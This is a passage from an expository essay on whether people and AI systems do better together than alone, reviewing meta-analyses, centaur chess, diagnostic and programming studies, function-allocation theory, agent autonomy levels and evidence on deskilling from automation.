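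Byun and Wilder's mathematical argument concerns a person who doesn't know how good the AI is, as is usual with a new model. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to outcomes, she could gain from any information it added to her own. Without that knowledge, she can be sure of gaining only if she and the AI tend to err in opposite directions, or if her own judgement is poor enough to make up for the errors they share. Byun and Wilder see the second case as closer to automation than to complementarity. They compare the team with the person alone, so even a guaranteed gain would not show that the team beats the AI.

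People can also read too much into an AI's agreement. Suppose a doctor sees in a patient's notes that he has been to Ghana, and suspects malaria. An AI system reads the same notes and suggests malaria too. She becomes nearly certain, although the second opinion adds hardly any information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, which it calls correlation neglect. In the model, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because she gives it too much weight, and a very strong AI would do better without her. The two can do better together than either alone only if the AI is strong enough to help her but not so strong that it would do better without her. This range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with hers, and with enough overlap it disappears.

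### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

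The teams did better than the people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues wrote that, in practice, it would have been better to use the person or the AI alone if only the performance the experimenters measured mattered. That assumes somebody knew beforehand which of them was better. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss slightly, because the higher of two imperfectly measured scores tends to be the one that luck favoured.

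The average combines two cases with very different results. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the team did better than the person (*g* = 0.74) but worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
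|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. By the formula, if the errors were independent, the hotel judges would have had to settle about 69 per cent of disagreements correctly to match the AI, and their result corresponds to about 60 per cent. Most people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews is close to chance, so it isn't surprising that the judges could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

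Teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (−0.27) and better when creating something, such as text or images (0.19). The gain could be chance, since only 34 results concerned creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide. A person can decide what a picture should show and leave the AI to fill in the background, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

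That arrangement is quite different from what Licklider proposed. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, interprets the loss in decisions and the gain in creation as a "performance paradox" in the tradition Licklider began. But Licklider wanted each partner to do a different part of the work, and only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts in advance. Those three produced four results, with an average gain of 0.22 that could easily be due to chance. The 2024 figures are therefore good evidence about people who check an AI's answers but very weak evidence about symbiosis.

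Nearly all of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second review, limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the agents will do this again as new studies appear.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
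|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 74 papers, mostly not on generative AI | 420 papers, all on generative AI |
| Team compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The team's loss against the better partner working alone looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have changed. Few studies could have found complementarity, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new review came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, could show that AI helped people but not that people helped the AI.

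The 2026 review has more evidence on dividing the work between the person and the AI. Teams that divided it did better on both comparisons, with the person alone and with the better partner. Teams whose AI explained its answers gained more over the person alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such advantage over the better partner. They call these patterns exploratory. Experimenters may divide the work mainly in tasks that suit teams anyway, and a collection of separate studies can't show whether the division or the task produced the gain.

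The review has other weaknesses, most of which Vaccaro and colleagues point out. They checked the agents' work themselves, on only 30 papers at each stage. They left out preprints, so the newest models are probably missing. An hour-long study also cannot measure long-term effects, such as whether people lose the skills they hand over to an AI.

### Chess

Chess players tried human-computer teams long before psychologists ran these experiments. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners, and in 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each with a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the machines caught tactical blunders, leaving the players free to think about strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computer had cancelled Kasparov's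 advantage in calculation, so the partnership helped Topalov more. Neither of them played a computer working alone, so the match could not show complementarity.

In 2005, the website Playchess held a chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, and the prize money attracted grandmasters. Kasparov writes that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

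According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs from New Hampshire won the event. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had American ratings of 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. They used three ordinary computers and four chess programs, and won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and a strong colleague, who also had computers. Sceptics suspected that a famous player, perhaps Kasparov, was helping them. Kasparov denied it and pointed out that the rules would have allowed it.

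Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse process. People have often quoted this as a general law of working with AI, but it rests on one tournament, whose four-game final was decided by a single point. Both finalists were human-machine teams, so the evidence that a team could beat a machine alone comes from earlier rounds and later events. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines in freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008.

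The players in those teams said they could tell which positions they understood better than their program, even though the program was stronger than any human. *Modeling the Centaur* examines this by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Always choosing the better of their moves would make the pair considerably stronger, so a weaker player can in principle improve a stronger one. But a neural network with no chess expertise learned to make this choice, which had been the person's contribution in 2005, and did it better than the expert in the study.

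Correspondence chess shows what happened as engines improved. Players have days to consider each move, and the international federation lets them use any software. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), the new world champion describes how he used to win by finding moves that engines had missed. In 2017 he prepared a new twelfth move against the reigning Russian champion. People and engines had overlooked it because it seemed at first to lose a piece. He saw further, checked the idea with an engine and won.

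Within a few years, neural-network engines had closed most such gaps. Edwards won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Nickel's 2015 open letter, *Correspondence Chess*, put the share of drawn games at 80 to 90 per cent. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) put it at around 98 per cent in many tournaments.

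These draws don't directly show whether a person still improves an engine, because every player has one. But if some people contributed much more than others, they ought to win more often than they do. The simplest explanation is that engines now make so few mistakes that a partner has almost nothing left to correct, even less than the doctor has with the 98 per cent AI.

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether a person and one of the newest chess engines play better together than either does alone. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026 and found relatively little research on collaboration. They also warn that even if people play better with AI, the team may not play better than the engine alone. For example, a club player using Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, will beat a grandmaster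 who has no computer, but would do just as well by copying Stockfish's moves.

### Diagnosis

Doctors can examine the patient, an advantage that chess players lack. Most experiments remove this advantage by giving the doctor and the AI the same scan or written case.

Campagner and colleagues tested their condition on seven datasets from studies of scans, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from their published counts, gives the share of overrides in which the doctor was right.

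| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

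The doctors did better with the AI than without it in all seven. The teams beat the AI alone in only three, the same three in which the doctors were right more than half the time when they overrode the AI. In each of those, the doctors had been slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, which fits the pattern in the 2024 review.

Campagner and colleagues found that doctors in the four failures kept their original answer in 68 to 87 per cent of their disagreements with the AI, although the AI was right in 56 to 68 per cent of them. The doctors were overruling the AI too often, which seems to conflict with the paper's explanation of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. This may be because the doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, and people are reluctant to give up an answer they have just committed to. A study that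 showed the AI's answer first might well lead doctors to accept it too often.

The large gain on spinal X-rays deserves some caution because the study used only 12 images. The doctors in that study also dropped an answer that both they and the AI had given 26 times, and were wrong 16 of those times, but their overrides were good enough to make up for it. Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies. Both studies with a real system, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, found complementarity, but two studies are too few to support a general conclusion.

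These tasks have a small set of possible answers. Diagnosis is more open-ended, and language models have changed the results faster there. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors a set of difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

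So the team was not clearly better than the doctor alone and was much worse than the AI alone. This may be partly because the researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in using it. Many people might also treat a chatbot as a better search engine and ask it narrow questions, when it would have done better if given the whole case.

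In October 2026 Microsoft AI reported much larger differences in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its MAI-DxO system and a group of general physicians each worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

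The study did not test physicians working with MAI-DxO, so it provides no direct evidence on whether they would do better together, but their separate accuracy rates give some idea of how hard that would be. If their errors were independent, then in 100 of the very hard cases MAI-DxO would be right and the physician wrong in about 53, and the reverse would be true in about 6. A physician choosing between the two diagnoses would have to choose correctly in more than about 90 per cent of those 59 cases to do better than MAI-DxO alone. For the emergency cases, the threshold is about 82 per cent.

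A doctor and an AI might do better together than either alone in a real clinic, where she would know things the AI did not. She can see that a patient winces when he sits down, or that he looks at his wife before answering a question about drinking. Such information makes her errors less like the AI's and gives her a reason to overrule it in one case and not in another. A simulated case leaves this information out unless its writer included it.

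### Programming

It has been surprisingly hard to measure whether AI helps programmers, even though they have used it more heavily than almost any other profession. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

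Here the developers would have been quicker alone, so the team failed the easier comparison. The result applies to people working on code they had known for years, with the tools of early 2025. It also shows that people can think AI is helping when it is slowing them down, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask how much it helps.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less. The margin of error for each estimate included no effect.

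METR did not trust these figures and thought the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them unaided. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial left out the largest gains. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

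Neither trial included an AI working alone, so neither could show complementarity. In 2025 this hardly mattered, since few people would have let an AI change a large project unsupervised. It matters more now that one developer can set several agents to work and come back later. An agent working alone takes very little of her time, so a trial that measured only hours would favour leaving her out. To find out whether she adds anything, METR would also have to check whether the code is better when she guides the agent than when she only gives it the task.

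## How does the idea shape the design of AI assistants and agents?

Designers of systems in which people and machines work together have to decide which tasks each will do, a choice engineers call function allocation. Because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, designers have to make this choice task by task, and may have to make it again when a better model comes out.

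### Lists of who does what

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained the best-known list of what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its 11 entries.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
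| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when they need it | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

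Fitts's list has a lot in common with the division of labour Licklider proposed nine years later, but the two differ on whether people or machines are better at doing many things at once. Fitts credited machines with this ability, while Licklider thought that computers could do only one or a few things at a time and that people had many channels working in parallel. Both were probably right, since Fitts was comparing people with machines of all kinds and Licklider was describing how a computer worked inside.

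By 2026 AI systems had caught up with people on several entries in the left-hand column. They recognise speech, and on TasteVal's research tasks, which take judgment, the best of them chose experiments at least as efficiently as the human experts. Fitts and his co-authors had allowed for such progress, since they compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that they "cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

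The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that no such list, even an updated one, could help people and automation work together. They rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They argued that handing a task to a machine also changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

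When AI agents take over tasks, people can gain a new one, which is keeping track of the agents. (An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step.) *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people now spend time building tools to keep track of them. A list of which existing tasks go to people and which to machines would miss this new work. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so most workplaces are probably nowhere near this point.

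De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a theory of which functions people end up automating, not as a method for designing a particular system. They think it captures the most important regularity of automation, that people automate a function when the machine does it better. They point out that more detailed methods tend to work only in narrow settings. One such method uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long the car should delay a message to the driver. They also cite a 1997 review which found that designers still used Fitts's list, or some version of it, more than any other technique.

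This seems right as a rough prediction, but it fails as a rule for designers when machine time is scarce, as in Simon's example of the invoices and the trenches, or when handing over a task takes longer than doing it. An AI system may write a better email than a manager, but if she needs ten minutes to explain the background and could write the email in five, she should write it herself.

### Sharing the initiative

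Fitts's list permanently assigns each function to either people or machines. By the 1990s some engineers questioned this, since either a person or a computer could do many tasks acceptably. The choice could instead depend on the situation at the time.

In 1997, Pattie Maes, who built software agents that acted for their users, publicly debated Ben Shneiderman, who wanted better ways for people to operate computers directly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper sets out twelve principles for systems in which either the person or the computer can take the initiative, and illustrates them with LookOut, an assistant for email.

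When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its wording how likely she was to want to make an appointment. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It then either did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. Horvitz showed how to choose among these actions by comparing their expected value to the user.

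The method is easiest to follow as a calculation of costs. Suppose that failing to help when she wants help costs her 10 points of annoyance, that helping when she doesn't want it also costs 10, and that a question costs 2 either way. If *p* is the probability that she wants help, the expected costs are

doing nothing: 10*p*

acting: 10(1 − *p*)

asking: 2

Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 20 per cent, asking is best between 20 and 80 per cent, and acting is best above 80 per cent. If the action is deleting a folder and an unwanted deletion carries a penalty of 100 points, the lower threshold stays at 20 per cent, but the assistant should delete the folder without asking only if it is more than 98 per cent sure. The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the assistant should be surer before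 it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so it should act when it is less sure.

Horvitz also wanted an uncertain assistant to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut could not tell which day a message meant, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. It waited before offering help, and longer if the message was long, because Horvitz had found that people wanted time to read.

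Today's agents face the same choice in much longer jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 35 per cent of cases. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. LookOut's users could set the thresholds, whereas Claude Code's users depend on behaviour the model learned in training.

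People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it before their 750th session, which would also raise the share of sessions that experienced users run without approval.

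A computer can also share the initiative by changing what is on the screen. In *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, Rost (2026) imagines someone sketching a garden on a tablet while a language model writes new software around the drawing. A slider appears that shows the garden in different seasons, and when the user draws a pond, a note suggests a filter. The tablet goes further than the desk display Licklider wanted because it adds tools the user did not request. Rost's examples are scenarios rather than tests of a working system, so they don't show whether people would find such suggestions helpful or keep dismissing them.

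### Giving an agent a goal

Licklider observed that people give each other goals but had to give computers courses, meaning every step in order. AI agents now accept goals, and usage data show how people divide the work with them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a model read each session and list the important decisions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write). A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took about ten actions per instruction.

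This is quite close to the division Licklider proposed, but the agent also made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions, which he would have given mostly to people.

Giving an agent a goal takes less detail than giving it a list of steps, but the person still has to know what to ask for. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. Novices achieved verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Knowing how to program mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

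One weakness of these figures is that the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared similar tasks with one another, which helps but cannot entirely remove the problem.

### How much independence to allow

For decades, engineers have ranked machines by how independently they operate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role.

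| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a risky step |
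| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only monitor it |

Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with one that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, in which the AI is the consultant and gives advice when asked. A company that advertises a "consultant" agent could therefore mean one that leads the work or one that waits for questions.

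Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy need not rise with ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must get permission for each action, while a simple program that can use only a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised. This matters for systems with uneven abilities, because a designer can let the same model format references without supervision but require it to ask before changing any data.

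Licklider's symbiosis is closest to level 2, where Feng and colleagues expect the most frequent exchanges between user and agent. They recommend this level when the agent cannot do some of the work reliably, or when people want to do part of it themselves.

How much people delegate depends on how they reach the model. Anthropic (2026) classified 52 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation, in which the user learns something, works through a task in rounds or gets feedback, and 45 per cent as automation. Automation had been ahead in the previous report. The trade publication PPC Land reported augmentation at 53 per cent in February 2026. According to Anthropic, businesses that connect the model to their own programs mostly automate. These percentages are a poor guide to how much work people hand over, because a request for a synonym and an instruction that sets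 off an hour of work each count as one conversation.

### Tool or teammate?

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, still argues that computers should be tools under human control. According to Tong, Shneiderman plots designs on two separate scales, human control and automation, and wants designs that are high on both. For example, a modern digital camera measures the light and steadies the image by itself, but the photographer still controls the picture. Shneiderman wants designers to stop describing AI systems as "intelligent autonomous teammates". Tong explains that this language makes it unclear who is responsible for mistakes and encourages designers to imitate human social behaviour in their systems.

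Dekker and Woods, by contrast, wanted automated systems to become "team players" that coordinate their work with people. Agents have strengthened their argument. Simple tools don't need to report problems, but an agent that works alone for forty minutes should ask about ambiguous instructions and admit when it has failed, as people expect a colleague to do.

Part of this disagreement is only about appearance. LookOut did the same calculations whether it ran with ordinary windows or as an animated character that spoke to the user and nodded when dismissed. So designers can build a system that asks good questions without giving it a face. Shneiderman's warning about metaphors seems sound, since a friendly character may lead people to assume that it understands more than it does. But companies have commercial reasons to ignore the warning. Stockman points out in *Generative AI and the Ethical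 Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis* that Microsoft has advertised its Copilot assistant as "your everyday AI companion".

It is unclear whether control and automation can both stay high as agents do more. A camera can combine both because the photographer sees the picture at once and can take another. An employee whose agents produce work that would take half a week to read can stop them at any time, but may not know when she should. Shneiderman's goal therefore depends on giving people quick ways to check the work as well as the power to stop the agents.

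#### Did Licklider mean an equal partner?

Tong traces the teammate side of the dispute to Licklider, whose vision he describes as a "co-equal partnership". The 1960 paper partly supports this description. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague. He also wrote that users of his desk display would interact with the computer much as they would "with another engineer", one who was also a draftsman, a calculator and "many other valuable partners all in one".

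But Licklider never called the partners equal, and his division of labour gave people the lead. Stockman also reads him as giving people the steering role. The computer in the paper is closest to a very fast junior colleague.

Licklider's work also doesn't support the view that people should always be in charge, since he conceded that machines would dominate later. If he imagined equality at all, it would have been a temporary stage between human and machine dominance.

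### Testing the pair

Most AI tests have the system work without a human partner. Andreas Haupt and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson proposed in 2025 that developers should also use "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. They argued that developers improve whatever the tests measure, so testing AI alone pushes them towards replacing people. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, makes a related case about creative work, where the finished drawing or story doesn't show how the person and the AI adapted to each other.

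AI systems can rank differently when tested with a user than when tested alone. Suppose system A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but does not mark any answers as doubtful. The user has no time to check them all, so the pair scores 90. System B gets only 85 right but marks 20 answers as doubtful, including 12 of its 15 mistakes. The user checks those 20, corrects 9 of the mistakes and leaves the 8 correct answers alone. This pair scores 94, although a developer who tested the systems alone would choose A.

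Tests of a person and an AI working together cost more than tests of the AI alone, because someone has to recruit people, and the results depend on who they are. A pair that includes an expert may do well with a system that would mislead a novice. A pair could also score well even when the AI would do better by itself, so a good test would measure the AI alone as well.

### The case for full automation

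In the team experiments, adding a person usually lowered the score when the AI was better than the person, which gives designers a reason to leave people out in those cases.

Another reason is that people are slow to reply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that waiting for human input causes 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions. This doesn't show how much faster the work would go without people, because that depends on how long the delays are compared with the work itself. But as agents get faster, waiting for people will take up a growing share of the total time.

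Anthropic also thinks people give its agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models improved over the same months, so this doesn't show that intervening less caused the success.

People need not regret every task that a machine takes over. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, divides the effects of technology on human mental work into harmful displacement, beneficial enhancement and neutral replacement. One example is the alarm clock, which took over the job of the knocker-upper, who woke workers by tapping on their windows.

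Licklider objected that SAGE's operators got whatever the engineers had failed to automate. A company that plans to automate a whole job may leave its staff with similar leftovers, such as approving payments the agent cannot classify and apologising to customers it has confused. It seems safer to automate particular tasks completely and then design a sensible job from the rest. The best candidates are tasks in which mistakes are easy to find and undo. These may be common, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of its agents' actions for outside customers were irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. Designing the remaining job takes effort too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around the AI.

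### One dataset, three designs

Licklider's comparison of six speech experiments illustrates how much an assistant's design matters. Suppose a researcher today has to compare the same six curves of how well listeners understood speech in noise, each with its own definition of the speech-to-noise ratio. The fourth paper does not make clear whether it uses the speech's peak or average level. Peaks are roughly 12 decibels higher, so a wrong guess would shift the whole curve by that much and could make the listeners look far worse than those in the other experiments.

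When the AI is used as a tool, the researcher reads the papers and decides how to convert each set of measurements. The AI finds passages when she asks, completes her code and draws the graphs. The job takes her perhaps an hour, whereas it took Licklider several. She is likely to notice the gap in the fourth paper because she has to choose a conversion for it herself.

When the AI works as a partner, she asks it to put the six curves on the same scale. It reads the papers, proposes a conversion for each, starts on the five clear ones and then asks her about the fourth. She remembers that the laboratory that produced it always measured peaks, and answers in a minute or two. When the curves appear, she sees that one is steeper than the rest and asks whether the listeners in that study heard whole sentences or single words. The AI checks the papers while she looks at the other five.

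When the AI works as an automatic service, she gives the same instruction and comes back later to a graph and a paragraph of conclusions. The AI has assumed that the fourth author measured average levels and has listed this assumption at the end. If she reads the list, she can correct the mistake. If she reads only the paragraph, she may conclude that the fourth group of listeners had poor hearing.

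Horvitz's method can help decide whether an AI should act as a partner or an automatic service. Suppose the AI is 70 per cent sure of its guess, answering a question takes the researcher 2 minutes, and a wrong conversion loses her an hour. Guessing would lose her 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the AI should ask. If it were 97 per cent sure, guessing would lose her only 1.8 minutes on average, so it could go ahead.

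The better choice also depends on the number of datasets. If she wanted to compare 500 experiments, answering a 2-minute question about each would take nearly 17 hours, and one wrong conversion would hardly change the overall pattern. The automatic service would then be better, as long as she checked a sample of its assumptions.

The calculation leaves out one advantage of working as partners. The researcher's original instruction did not include her question about sentences and single words. She thought of it only because she was looking at the curves while there was still time to change the analysis.

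## Can people keep the role of setting goals and judging results?

Licklider's division of labour needs people who can direct the work and judge the results. He complained that the people in semi-automatic systems are "there more to help than to be helped", which is a reason to doubt that people with such skills will always be available. But he did not discuss how years of helping a machine would affect a person's abilities.

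### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, took up that problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often regarded operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as they could. This left them with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

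Taking over from an automatic controller is the hardest part of an operator's job, because it happens only when something has gone wrong, and it is also the part operators practise least. Bainbridge compared how experts and beginners move a plant's output to a new level. An expert raises it smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again, and would then make a beginner's mistakes when the plant is already malfunctioning.

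Knowledge also fades without use. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, which nobody can do before an emergency. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day worked well because their operators had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Many of the people who now check AI-written programs similarly learned to judge code by writing it.

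Watching the system is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator, since the plant's owners had installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator did.

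Some operators seem to have understood this. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual control.

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the training should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the problems remained, although the machines had become faster and more reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea to the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, which can also make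 a problem worse.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, and later evidence supports only part of it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a 2014 study of automation in aviation found that pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. For anyone who wants people to supervise AI, these losses are more worrying than a loss of manual skill would be.

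### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using such a system in late 2021. The centers used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

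The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before they began using the AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards on days when they worked without it.

Several details make it doubtful that this is a serious loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients the doctors examined without AI.

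Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something other than unaided skill may have changed, such as the patients or the workload. The doctors may also have looked less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

The doctors had not stopped practising, since they still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, or 47 per cent, without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors had lost attention more than skill, and their attention might recover fairly quickly.

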